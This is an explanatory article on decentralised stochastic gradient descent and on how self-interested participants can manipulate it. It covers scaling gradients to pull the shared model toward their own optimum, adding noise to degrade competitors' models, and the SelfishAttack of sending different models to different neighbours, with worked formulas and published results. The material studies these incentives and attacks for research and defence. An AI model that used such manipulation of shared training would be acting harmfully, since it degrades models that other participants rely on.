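# Strategic gradient manipulation in decentralised stochastic gradient descent, and how it differs from Byzantine faults

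## How decentralised training works and what it takes on trust

Decentralised stochastic gradient descent (decentralised SGD) lets many parties train one machine-learning model together without a central server and without handing over their data. Each party, called an agent, might be a company, a phone, a robot or a machine in a data centre. It keeps its own copy of the model, which it repeatedly averages with the copies of a few neighbours and then corrects using its private data. Strategic gradient manipulation occurs when an agent deliberately falsifies this correction for its own benefit. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* that almost all existing algorithms of this kind assume that no agent does this.

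### From one learner to a network

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has a single learner. A model is a list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly a given setting x of the parameters fits the data. The gradient of the loss at x points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner multiplies the gradient by a small step size η, subtracts the result from x, and repeats. Finding the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so the learner estimates it from a small random batch. The method is called stochastic because each estimate has some random error, although the estimates are right on average.

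In the decentralised version, agent i holds parameters xᵢ(t) at round t and computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ(t) from its own data. It then sets

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − η(t) gᵢ(t)

The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's parameters. Agent i then sends xᵢ(t+1) to its neighbours, and the next round begins.

Angelia Nedić and Asuman Ozdaglar published an early form of the method, with exact rather than estimated gradients, in 2009. For some years engineers regarded it as a compromise for networks where no central server was possible. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, argued that it could be the better choice even where a server was available, because no machine has to talk to all the others. In their tests, on up to 112 graphics processors, it ran as much as ten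 times faster than well-tuned centralised training when the network was slow. (Some authors take the gradient step first and average afterwards. Lian and colleagues' analysis covers both orders.)

Agent i's local objective, fᵢ(x), is the expected loss of model x on agent i's own data. The network objective, F(x), is the average of all the agents' local objectives, and training should minimise it. Each agent computes and follows only the gradient of its own local objective, not the gradient of F. The algorithm relies on averaging to turn these separate updates into a step that is good for the network.

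### Why averaging brings the agents to agreement

It helps to leave the gradients out at first and look at the averaging alone. Take five agents in a ring, each talking only to the agent on either side. Each gives a weight of 0.3 to each neighbour's value and the remaining 0.4 to its own, as in Chen and Wang's experiments. The table of all these weights is the mixing matrix, W:

```
0.4  0.3  0    0    0.3
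0.3  0.4  0.3  0    0
0    0.3  0.4  0.3  0
0    0    0.3  0.4  0.3
0.3  0    0    0.3  0.4
```

Suppose the agents start with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, in order around the ring. Agent 1's neighbours are agents 2 and 5, so its next value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.3. After one round the five values are 3.3, 1.0, 2.0, 4.8 and 4.9. After two rounds they are 3.09, 1.99, 2.54, 3.99 and 4.39. The gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks from 10 to 3.9 to 2.4, while the mean stays at 3.2.

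*Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging* (Xiao and Boyd, 2004) shows that repeated averaging brings every agent to the mean of the starting values, whatever those values are, if and only if W meets three conditions. Each row must sum to 1, so that agents who already agree continue to agree. Each column must also sum to 1, which gives each agent's value the same total weight across the network and so keeps the mean unchanged. The third condition is on W's eigenvalues, the factors by which W multiplies particular patterns of values without changing their shape. The pattern in which all agents hold the same value has eigenvalue 1, and every other eigenvalue must be smaller than 1 in absolute value.

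The eigenvalues of the five-agent ring are 0.4 + 0.6 cos(2πk/5) for k = 0 to 4, which gives 1 once, about 0.585 twice and about −0.085 twice. Patterns with eigenvalue 0.585 are high on one side of the ring and low on the other, and they fade slowly because each agent's neighbours hold values much like its own. Patterns with eigenvalue −0.085 are jagged, and one round of averaging nearly removes them. Any disagreement is a mixture of the two kinds, so the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, 0.585, sets the worst-case speed. Measured as the root of the summed squared distances from the mean, at most 58.5% of the disagreement remains after one round and less than 0.5% after ten.

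The absolute value matters because a large negative eigenvalue can also prevent agreement. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, give the example of two agents who each adopt the other's value entirely. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the agents swap values for ever.

On a ring, adding agents also slows agreement, because information from the far side has to pass through more intermediaries. With the same weights and fifty agents, there are two dozen intermediaries and the second eigenvalue is about 0.995, so a round of averaging may remove only about half a per cent of the disagreement.

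### When the agents want different models

Agents usually draw their data from different distributions, so they would each prefer a different model. This difference is called heterogeneity. Without it, averaging would only have to smooth out noise. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich, 2026) measures heterogeneity with a number ζ, where ζ² is an upper bound on the squared distance between the local gradients and the network's gradient, averaged over the agents.

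As a small example, the five agents in the ring can train a model that is a single number x. Agent i has the local objective (x − mᵢ)², where mᵢ is its preferred value, and the five preferred values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. This is a one-dimensional case of the mean-estimation problem that Chen and Wang analyse, in which each agent sees only noisy samples centred on its mᵢ. The noise is the reason to collaborate, since an agent that knew its mᵢ exactly would do better alone.

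The gradient of (x − mᵢ)² is 2(x − mᵢ). Averaging the update rule over the five agents makes the mixing terms collapse, because the columns of W add up to 1, and what remains (noise aside) is

x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − 2η(t) (x̄(t) − 3.2)

where x̄ is the mean of the agents' parameters. In other words, the mean moves exactly as a single learner would if it held everybody's data, and it heads for 3.2. That is the minimum of the network objective, which works out as 12.56 + (x − 3.2)². The average loss of 12.56 is the price of making five agents with different preferences share one number, and no choice of x can bring it lower.

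| Agent | Preferred value m | Loss at x = 3.2 | Gradient at x = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.24 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.84 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.44 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 46.24 | −13.6 |

The last column is the one to remember. At the network's optimum the agents' gradients have not vanished. Agents 1 to 4 still pull downwards, with a combined force of 13.6, and agent 5 pulls upwards with the same force. The model rests at 3.2 because the pulls cancel. (In Takezawa and colleagues' measure, ζ² for this network is 50.24, the mean of the squared gradients in the table.)

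Even when every agent is truthful, a constant step size keeps the agents' copies from fully agreeing, because each agent's gradient pulls its copy away from the others as fast as averaging pulls it back. In the example, with exact gradients and η fixed at 0.1, the copies settle at about 2.66, 2.25, 2.68, 3.57 and 4.84. Their mean is correct, but none of the individual copies is. Cutting η to 0.01 narrows the range to between 3.06 and 3.42. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, proved more generally that for convex losses and a fixed step size, the error falls until it reaches a floor that depends on the step size.

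Chen, Michelusi and colleagues split that floor into a part due to gradient noise and a part due to heterogeneity. In their bound on the squared error, the heterogeneity part grows with the square of the step size and with the inverse square of 1 − λ₂, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of W. Going from five agents on the ring to fifty multiplies the inverse-square factor by roughly 7,700. This is an upper bound, so the real penalty may be smaller, but it fairly clearly grows with the size of the ring.

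Takezawa and colleagues showed that every eigenvalue of W, not only the second-largest, affects how quickly training converges. This is because the noise in different agents' gradients is independent, so it spreads over all the patterns of disagreement instead of building up in the one that fades slowest. In a test with 200 agents that all shared one dataset of handwritten digits, they altered the other eigenvalues while holding the second-largest fixed, and the final loss changed as their theory predicted. The effect of heterogeneity still depends on the slowest pattern, so the shape of the network matters most when the agents' data differ.

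The simplest way to remove the floor is to shrink the step size over time. Chen and Wang use η(t) = η₀/(t+1)ᵛ with v between 0 and 1, which falls slowly enough for the model to still reach the optimum. For the mean-estimation problem, they show that the expected squared distance between the average model and the optimum shrinks in proportion to the step size. The disagreement between the copies also goes to zero. With truthful agents and shrinking steps, all five copies in the example therefore end at 3.2, with an average loss of 12.56.

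A newer variant, gradient tracking, removes the part of the floor caused by heterogeneity without shrinking the steps. Each agent also maintains and shares a running estimate of the network's average gradient, and uses that estimate instead of its own gradient to take each step. Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed (2026), in *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking*, note that the bias disappears with exact gradients and a small enough constant step. The running estimates are still built from the gradients agents supply, so the variant depends on truthful agents as much as the plain method does.

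### What the neighbours cannot check

The first term in the update combines parameters that agents send to one another. Each agent computes the second term, the gradient step, entirely on its own machine. Its neighbours receive the resulting parameters but never the data, and in plain decentralised SGD they never receive the gradient either.

On the ring, agent 2 on its own cannot work out agent 1's gradient step. It knows its own parameters and sees agent 1's before and after a round, but it does not see the parameters that agent 5 sent to agent 1. If agents 2 and 5 pooled what they know, and knew the weights and the step size, they could find agent 1's gradient by subtraction. More elaborate versions of this work in practice. In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024), attackers treat every message they receive as an equation, solve for individual agents' gradients, and use those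 to reconstruct training examples, sometimes belonging to agents that are not their neighbours.

Recovering the gradient an agent used threatens its privacy but does very little to keep it honest. To check whether the agent should have used that gradient, the attackers would need its true data, and keeping those data private is a major reason for decentralising the training.

An unusual gradient does not prove that an agent is lying, either. Honest gradients are noisy, and they also differ between agents when the agents' data differ. Agent 5's gradient at 3.2 is more than twice the size of any other agent's and points the opposite way, yet agent 5 reports it truthfully. Its neighbours cannot tell whether its data are unusual or it is exaggerating.

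Whether an agent would want to exaggerate depends on what it cares about, which the literature describes using three ideas from game theory. An agent's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. In the five-agent example, the natural choice is the negative of the agent's own loss, rather than of the average loss over the network, so the truthful outcome gives agent 4 a utility of −0.04 and agent 5 a utility of −46.24. A strategic agent departs from the protocol only when this raises its own utility, whereas a Byzantine agent may send anything. Byzantine agents are the older concern in distributed computing, and *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) sets out to defend against them.

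An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest utility, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Decentralised SGD, as usually written, assumes that all agents are truthful. This would be a safe assumption among self-interested agents if it were a Nash equilibrium for everyone to be truthful. In the five-agent example it is not, because an agent can lower its own loss by scaling up its gradient.

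## Why an agent gains by scaling up its gradient

In the five-agent example, truthful training ends at x = 3.2, where agent 5's upward pull of 13.6 balances the downward pull of the other four. Suppose agent 5 now triples every gradient before using it, while the others stay truthful. Its pull at 3.2 becomes 40.8, so the model starts to rise. As it rises, agent 5's true gradient shrinks and the others' gradients grow, until the forces balance again:

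3 × 2(10 − x) = 2x + 2(x − 1) + 2(x − 2) + 2(x − 3)

The solution is x = 36/7, or about 5.14.

| Agent | Preferred value | Loss at 3.2 (all truthful) | Loss at 5.14 (agent 5 triples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.24 | 26.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.84 | 17.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.44 | 9.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 10 | 46.24 | 23.59 |
| Average | | 12.56 | 16.33 |

Agent 5 roughly halves its own loss. Everyone else does worse, and the average loss rises by 30%.

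### The weight an agent takes for itself

The same calculation works for any number of agents N and any scaling factor a, the number by which the strategic agent i multiplies its true gradient. Averaging the update rule over all agents makes the mixing terms collapse, as they did in the truthful case. Leaving noise aside, what remains is

x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − (2η(t)/N) [a(xᵢ(t) − mᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (xⱼ(t) − mⱼ)]

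If the agents' copies agree, every xⱼ equals x̄ and the bracket simplifies to (a + N − 1)(x̄ − m̂), where

m̂ = (a mᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ mⱼ) / (a + N − 1)

The model therefore moves toward m̂, a weighted mean in which agent i counts a times and every other agent counts once. Agent i's weight is a/(a + N − 1) instead of 1/N. For agent 5 with a = 3, that is 3/7 instead of 1/5.

Write m̄ for the true mean, 3.2 in the example, and D for the distance between mᵢ and m̄. The other agents' preferred values add up to N m̄ − mᵢ, and substituting this into m̂ gives two distances:

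mᵢ − m̂ = [N/(a + N − 1)] (mᵢ − m̄)

m̂ − m̄ = [(a − 1)/(a + N − 1)] (mᵢ − m̄)

Squaring the first shows that agent i's loss shrinks by the factor (N/(a + N − 1))². The network objective equals its minimum plus the squared distance from m̄, so it rises by the square of the second, ((a − 1)/(a + N − 1))² D². With N = 5, a = 3 and D = 6.8, the factor is 25/49 and the rise is 3.77, which matches the table.

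A small exaggeration lowers agent 5's loss much more than it raises the average loss. With a = 1.1, agent 5's loss falls by 1.80, while the average rises by only 0.018. The truthful model minimises the network objective, so small changes to the model barely affect the average, but agent 5's own objective still has a slope at that point. The average rises so little because it combines agent 5's gain with the other four agents' losses, which rise by 1.88 in total, slightly more than agent 5's falls.

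Scaling up a gradient has less effect in a larger network. To halve its distance from the model, an agent must scale its gradient by a = N + 1, which is 6 with five agents and 101 with a hundred.

### Shrinking steps and enough rounds

Chen and Wang prove these results in Lemma 1, for models with any number of parameters and for noisy gradients. They assume that one agent uses the same a > 1 in every round and the rest are truthful. The mixing matrix W is symmetric and brings the agents to agreement, and the step size shrinks as η₀/(t+1)ᵛ, with η₀ below 1/2.

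After T rounds, the strategic agent's expected loss is at most

( N D/(a + N − 1) + √(c η(T)) )²

where c is a constant that depends on the noise, the starting point, the scaling factor, the agents' preferred values and W. The second term fades as the steps shrink, which leaves the factor derived above. Until then it could hide the gain, so the lemma also requires that T + 1 exceed

[ η₀ C (a + N − 1)² / ((a − 1)² D²) ]^(1/v)

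with C another constant of the same kind as c. The required number of rounds grows without limit as a approaches 1 or D approaches 0. It is only a sufficient number, and the gain may well appear sooner.

The communication graph affects only these constants. The derivation of m̂ assumed that all copies agree. When they don't, the update of the mean has an extra term, −(2η(t)(a − 1)/N)(xᵢ(t) − x̄(t)). This term is zero for a truthful agent because a − 1 is zero, so the graph never affects the mean. A strategic agent's copy moves closer to mᵢ than the others do. Its true gradient is smaller there, so it moves the mean less than the formula predicts, by an amount that depends on W. Shrinking step sizes remove the disagreement between the copies, and therefore the effect of the graph.

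The effect persists with a fixed step size. On the five-agent ring with exact gradients, a = 3 and η = 0.1, the mean settles at 4.36 rather than 5.14, while agent 5's own copy settles at 7.11. At η = 0.01, the mean settles at 5.01 and agent 5's copy at 5.46. But larger steps don't make manipulation less attractive if agent 5 keeps its copy for its own use. At η = 0.1, manipulation lowers that copy's loss from about 26.6 under truthful training to 8.4.

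Because W is symmetric, the averaging gives every agent equal influence. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* (Chen and Sayed, 2013) covers the general case, in which some agents may have more listeners than others. With small fixed steps, the agents settle close to a point where a weighted sum of their gradients is zero. Agent k's weight is proportional to its step size multiplied by its entry in the Perron vector, which lists the share each agent's starting value would have in the final consensus if there were no gradients. A symmetric W makes every share 1/N, so the agents' weights differ only if their step sizes do. Multiplying an agent's gradient by *a* has the same effect as multiplying its step size by *a*.

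Engineers sometimes use this effect deliberately. *Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (Yuan, Ying and colleagues, 2017) sets each agent's step size in proportion to the weight the designer wants that agent to have, divided by the agent's Perron entry. A strategic agent makes the same adjustment secretly and in its own favour.

A model can also lean towards one participant by accident. In federated learning, participants often take several gradient steps on their own data before a central server averages their updates. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) shows, for quadratic losses, that training misses its intended optimum when honest participants take unequal numbers of these steps. If the steps are small, a participant whose fast machine takes three times as many steps as the others has about three times as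 much influence. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (2025) also considers connections that fail at different rates, and notes that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. A model that leans towards one participant is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. An agent could also get the benefits of scaling by quietly taking extra local steps, each with a genuine gradient.

### Losses of other shapes

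The argument also works for losses other than squared distance. An agent that scales its gradient by a > 1 makes the network minimise N F(x) + (a − 1) fᵢ(x) instead of N F(x), where F is the network objective and fᵢ is the agent's own. Let x* minimise F and x′ minimise the altered sum. Moving from x* to x′ cannot raise the altered sum or lower F, so it cannot raise fᵢ. The agent therefore never loses by scaling up, and for smooth losses it strictly gains unless its own gradient was already zero at x*. The argument assumes that training reaches the minimum, which is reasonable for convex losses but not for neural networks.

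Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example with four participants (clients) whose losses differ in steepness as well as position. A server averages the gradients, but decentralised training with shrinking steps would reach the same optimum. Client 1 has the loss x², so its true gradient is 2x. When it sends 6x instead, the optimum moves from 5/4 to 15/16.

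| Client | Loss function | Loss at 5/4 | Loss at 15/16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² | 1.563 | 0.879 | −0.684 |
| 2 | (x − 1)² + 1 | 1.063 | 1.004 | −0.059 |
| 3 | 3(x − 2)² + 2 | 3.688 | 5.387 | +1.699 |
| 4 | (x − 0.5)² + 3 | 3.563 | 3.191 | −0.371 |
| Average | | 2.469 | 2.615 | +0.146 |

Client 1's manipulation benefits three of the four clients, because clients 2 and 4 also prefer values below 5/4. The average loss still rises, because client 3's loss is three times as steep as the others' and rises by more than theirs fall combined. The manipulated model would win a vote among the clients three to one, so the other clients can't be relied on to object. Client 1's false gradient is also the same one that an honest client with the loss 3x² would send, and client 3's honest loss is just as steep.

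Chakarov and colleagues also tested neural networks, for which neither the formula nor the general argument holds. One of three clients scaled up its gradients while the other two were truthful. The client still had an incentive to scale, but the size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on the task. When the task was classifying the sentiment of tweets, the benefit was marginal even without any countermeasure.

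### Noise and the best scaling factor

In the limit that Lemma 1 describes, there is no best scaling factor a, because the agent's loss keeps falling towards zero as a grows. But an agent with more weight also relies more on its own noisy data and less on everyone else's, so a very large a can be a bad choice.

The trade-off is easiest to see with one sample per agent. Suppose agent j draws a single number with mean mⱼ and variance σ², and the shared model is the weighted mean of the N samples, with agent i counting a times. The model's expected squared distance from mᵢ has two parts. The squared bias is N²D²/(a + N − 1)², as before. The variance is (a² + N − 1)σ²/(a + N − 1)², since the noise in agent i's sample is multiplied by a and the noise in each of the others by 1. Together they give

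E(a) = [N²D² + (a² + N − 1)σ²] / (a + N − 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

aσ²(a + N − 1) = N²D² + (a² + N − 1)σ²

The a² terms cancel, and the rest rearranges to (a − 1)(N − 1)σ² = N²D². The best factor is therefore

a* = 1 + N²D² / ((N − 1)σ²)

For agent 5, with D = 6.8 and a standard deviation σ of 10, a* is about 3.89:

| Scaling factor | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
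|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (truthful) | 46.24 | 20.00 | 66.24 |
| 3 | 23.59 | 26.53 | 50.12 |
| 3.89 (best) | 18.57 | 30.73 | 49.30 |
| 10 | 5.90 | 53.06 | 58.96 |
| Own sample only | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When D is zero, a* is exactly 1, because an agent whose optimum is already at the true mean has nothing to correct, and extra weight would only add more of its own noise. Agent 4, which prefers 3, is close to this case. With the same σ, its best factor is 1.0025, so it is practically truthful.

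Noise limits how much every other agent exaggerates, but a* stays above 1 however noisy the data. At a = 1 the slope of E(a) is −2D²/N, which does not depend on σ. Equal weights minimise the variance, so raising a slightly above 1 adds very little to it, while the bias starts to fall immediately.

An agent that gains from truthful collaboration has an optimal factor a* below N + 1. It does better collaborating truthfully than using its own sample alone only if D² < σ²(N − 1)/N, and substituting this into the formula for a* gives the bound. With five agents, the bound is 6. An agent with a higher a* has data so good, or so unusual, that it would rather work alone than join truthfully.

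Chakarov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian model in which the agents' means are random draws from a common distribution. If an agent could see everyone's samples and all the data were equally noisy, its best estimate of its own mean would give its own samples more weight than any other agent's, unless all the means were the same. Extra weight on one's own data is therefore statistically sound for an agent building a model for itself, but it does harm here because all the agents share one model.

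### Scaling the sample instead of its weight

Chakarov and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 concerns a one-round game that looks much like the one above but works differently. Each client draws one sample and sends it to the server, which takes the plain average. Client 1 multiplies its sample by a constant c before sending it. Its weight stays at 1/N, and only the number it reports changes. If m₁(m₁ − m̄) > σ²/N, some c above 1 lowers its expected squared error, and the best choice is

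c = [m₁² + N m₁(m₁ − m̄)] / (m₁² + σ²)

For agent 5 in the noisy example, this gives c = 2.2 and an error of 54.72, which is better than being truthful but worse than the 49.30 from choosing the best weight. The best c and its error also depend on where zero is. Adding 100 to every agent's preferred value doesn't change how much the agents disagree, so a* stays the same. But the best c falls to about 1.3 and the error to 22.80, because a small percentage increase in a large sample moves the average a long way while magnifying the noise very little. In the original example, agent 1, whose preferred value is 0, cannot gain from any c above 1, since multiplying its sample only pushes it further from zero in whichever direction the noise moved it. It could gain by choosing its weight instead, with a* = 1.64.

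Chakarov and colleagues present the proposition as intuition for a single training step, and it serves that purpose well. A gradient measures the difference between the current model and the data, so "zero" in the one-round game corresponds to the model's starting point. Over many rounds, this point moves with the model. In a single round, agent 5 can overshoot, since any c above 4.4 moves the expected average past 10. In repeated training with small steps, its pull reverses as soon as the model passes 10, so even a very large a cannot move the resting point past agent 5's own optimum.

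### How strong the limits are in long training

Noise is a much weaker limit over many rounds than with one sample each. With shrinking steps it averages out, which is why σ is missing from the limit in Lemma 1. With fixed steps some of it remains, as Chen and Sayed emphasise. Their formula for the leftover error, applied to mean estimation with a small fixed step η, gives the shared model a variance of about

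ησ²(a² + N − 1) / (N(a + N − 1))

For σ = 10 and η = 0.01 in the five-agent example, the variance is 0.20 when agent 5 is truthful, 0.37 at a = 3 and 1.49 at a = 10. Going from truthful to a = 3 cuts the squared bias by more than 22 and adds only 0.17 to the variance. For large a, the variance grows roughly in proportion to a and eventually outweighs the remaining bias.

A fixed step size also risks instability. Yuan and colleagues showed in 2013 that convergence is guaranteed if the step size is at most (1 + λ)/L, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of W and L is the fastest rate at which any agent's gradient changes with the model. Scaling an agent's gradient by a factor a multiplies its rate by a as well. On the five-agent ring, λ is about −0.085 and L is 2a, so with η = 0.1 the guarantee holds up to a ≈ 4.6. The eigenvalues of the altered update show that, with a single manipulator, divergence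 actually begins at a ≈ 6.2. Above that, agent 5 overcorrects more each round, and the agents' copies of the model diverge, including its own. A step size of 0.01 extends the guarantee to a ≈ 46, and with shrinking steps the instability is only temporary.

The protocol may also limit how much an agent can gain by scaling up its gradient. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the training of a large language model over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another. Before combining their updates, the system rescaled each one relative to the median size, so that no participant could dominate just by sending a very large update. Plain decentralised SGD has no such step, so only the agent's own noise and the risk of instability limit the scaling.

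## Why a competitor corrupts the updates it sends

Agents scale up their gradients because they want different models. They can have another motive to corrupt their gradients even when they all want the same model. Suppose several banks train a fraud detector together and then compete for customers. Each bank benefits from having a good detector and from the other banks having bad ones. The simplest way for a bank to spoil the others' detectors is to add random noise to its gradients, but that also spoils its own detector.

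### What noise costs the agent that adds it

Take the five-agent ring again, with the step size η fixed at 0.01. Suppose agent 1 adds random noise to each of its gradients, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 100. If its samples have a standard deviation of 10, this is five times the noise its gradients already contain. The point around which the copies settle stays the same, but the copies now fluctuate more. Agent 1's own expected loss rises by about 2.2, that of its neighbours (agents 2 and 5) by about 1.1 each, and that of agents 3 and 4 by about 0.9 each. Agent 1 suffers most because the noise enters its own copy at full strength and reaches the others only after averaging has diluted it. (With shrinking step sizes, the noise would do no lasting harm.)

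An agent that cares only about its own loss would never do this. Suppose instead that its reward is

R = (rivals' average loss) − κ × (own loss)

where κ is the weight it puts on its own model. In the example, the noise raises the rivals' average loss by 0.96 and agent 1's own loss by 2.21. It therefore pays only if κ is below about 0.43, which means agent 1 must care more than twice as much about its rivals' losses as about its own.

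Adding noise harms the agent less if it can remove the noise from the copy it keeps, since it knows exactly what it added. If agent 1 leaves the noise out of its own final step, its loss rises by 1.2 instead of 2.2, and adding noise benefits it for any κ below about 0.79. In this simple example, agent 1 could even remove all of the noise. The effect of past noise depends only on the mixing matrix, the step sizes and the steepness of the losses, so if agent 1 knew these, it could calculate the effect and subtract it. The noise would then not raise agent 1's loss, and adding it would benefit agent 1 at any κ.

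### A game between competitors

Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analyse a game with this reward. Their agents are firms that learn together through a central server and compete afterwards. (Competing firms have other choices to make as well. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), they decide how much artificial data to generate for the joint training.)

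The basic game has one round and N agents, who all want to estimate the same unknown mean. V is the expected squared error of an agent that uses only its own sample average. Each agent is supposed to send its sample average to the server, which returns the average of all the messages. But an agent may add zero-mean noise of any size to its message, or shift it by an offset. Adding a modest amount of noise has the same effect as hiding some of its data, because an average of fewer samples is less precise.

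After the server replies, each agent can protect its own estimate by subtracting the exact effect of its own manipulation from the server's average. It can also mix the result with its own sample average, giving its own data an extra weight β between 0 and 1, where β = 1 means it ignores everyone else.

Dorner and colleagues show that the noise an agent adds does not affect its own error. If the noise has variance α², it raises the error of a rival j by (1 − βⱼ)²α²/N². More noise therefore always does more damage as long as the rival gives the server's average some weight, which it should, because even a very noisy message contains a little information. This means an agent can always gain by adding more noise, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in which all the manipulations are finite. As the noise grows, the messages become useless, and each agent is left with its own data and an error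 of V, instead of the V/N it would have had under truthful collaboration.

A small example shows why agents end up adding noise to their updates even if they would all prefer to be truthful. Five agents, with V = 100 and κ = 2, each choose between adding no noise and adding noise of variance 100. Each agent also sets its own β as well as it can.

| Who adds noise | This agent's error | Rivals' average error | This agent's reward |
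|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.0 | 20.0 | −20.0 |
| Only this agent | 20.0 | 23.8 | −16.2 |
| Everyone | 33.3 | 33.3 | −33.3 |
| Everyone except this agent | 33.3 | 30.4 | −36.2 |

An agent does better by adding noise whether or not the others do, yet all five do worse when everyone adds noise than when nobody does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on κ being above 1. The agents' rewards add up to (1 − κ) times their total error, so when κ is above 1, the group's total reward falls as total error rises. At κ = 1 the sum is always zero, so the agents as a group lose nothing when every model gets worse, although their customers might be worse off.

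The conclusion that collaboration becomes useless assumes that agents can add unlimited noise. A real firm might hesitate to send an implausible message, so Dorner and colleagues also consider a version with a cap on the noise. Every agent then adds as much as the cap allows. If the cap on the variance is r times V, each agent's error is V(1 + r)/(N + r). With r = 1 and many agents, this is about twice the error of truthful collaboration but still far below V. In the five-agent case, the error reaches 73 at r = 10 and 96 at r = 100. Competition still makes collaboration worse under a cap, but it destroys most of the benefit only when the cap is high enough to allow absurd-looking messages.

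### Many rounds of training

Dorner and colleagues extend the game to many rounds of stochastic gradient descent. Each agent adds noise to the gradients it sends, and decides in advance how much to add in each round. The agent can now subtract only the noise in its last message. Its earlier noise has already moved the shared model, so the other agents have computed their later gradients at different points. With a neural network, the agent has no practical way to work out what they would otherwise have sent.

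They do not calculate how much agents would manipulate in this longer game. They point out that the one-round game is a special case of it, so an equilibrium need not exist here either.

The experiments used two neural networks, one that recognised handwritten characters and one that judged the sentiment of tweets. Each writer or Twitter user was an agent. At each of 10,650 steps, the server averaged gradients from three randomly chosen agents. A third of the agents added noise, and the rest were truthful.

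Without noise, the models reached accuracies of 86% on handwriting and 68% on tweets. A noise level of 9 raised the final model's loss by 0.042 on handwriting, while a noise level of only 5 raised it by 0.079 on tweets. When the server used a median instead of a mean, the noisy agents could still do as much damage by adding more noise.

These figures measure the damage to the shared model. Apart from any penalties, the reward in the experiments was the final model's loss, which amounts to setting κ to zero. The results therefore confirm that noise harms real networks, but do not show whether an agent could do this and still keep a good model for itself.

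### Sending different models to different neighbours

Without a server, an agent has another way to protect itself, because it sends its parameters to each neighbour separately. It is supposed to send the same parameters to all of them, but the algorithm does not enforce this. A group of agents can therefore send true models to one another and false ones to everyone else. Agents cannot do this through a server, because the server combines all the updates into one model and returns it to everyone.

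*Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) presents an attack based on this idea, called SelfishAttack. Members of a coalition want better models than they could train among themselves, which gives them a reason to stay in the network. They also want better models than the agents outside the coalition have.

In each round, every agent trains its model on its own data, exchanges models with every other agent, and combines what it receives. The coalition knows how the outsiders combine models, and it sees the outsiders' models before it sends its own. For each outsider, it chooses false models that make the following quantity as small as possible:

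‖w − w_own‖² − γ‖w − w_honest‖²

Here w is the outsider's model after combining, w_own is the model it has trained on its own data, and w_honest is the model it would have got by combining only the outsiders' models. The first term keeps w close to w_own, so that the outsider still has something useful to send back in the next round. The second term pushes w away from w_honest. γ sets the balance between the two terms.

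Suppose the model is a single number and a coalition of one selfish agent faces three outsiders, whose values after local training are 4, 0 and 5. The outsider with 4 would have moved to 3 by averaging with the other two. If γ is zero, the selfish agent sends it 7. The average of 4, 0, 5 and 7 is 4, so the outsider stays where it was and learns nothing from the others. A positive γ would push it above 4, further from 3.

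Jia and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes), FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes) and Sent140 (positive and negative tweets). Six of the 20 agents formed the coalition. The outsiders combined models by plain averaging, by taking the median of each parameter, or by a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. The experiments also compared the attack with two ordinary poisoning attacks, which are meant only to damage the outsiders' models. TrimAttack pushes an outsider's combined model as far as possible from what it would otherwise be, and the other attack sends random numbers.

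The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, for the coalition first and the outsiders second.

| | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone truthful | 62.7 / 62.7 | 64.4 / 64.4 | 64.4 / 64.4 |
| SelfishAttack | 47.5 / 32.6 | 54.3 / 42.5 | 59.7 / 48.4 |
| TrimAttack | 20.7 / 16.5 | 52.4 / 51.3 | 45.6 / 44.0 |
| Random numbers | 9.8 / 8.9 | 61.9 / 61.7 | 61.3 / 60.9 |

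SelfishAttack put the coalition at least 11 percentage points ahead under all three rules, while neither poisoning attack gave it a lead of more than about 4 points. On FEMNIST the lead was 12.3 points with plain averaging, 12.8 with the median and 4.5 with the trimmed mean. On Sent140 it was 15.2, 12.1 and 8.5. (The tables have no error bars, so differences of a point or so may mean little.)

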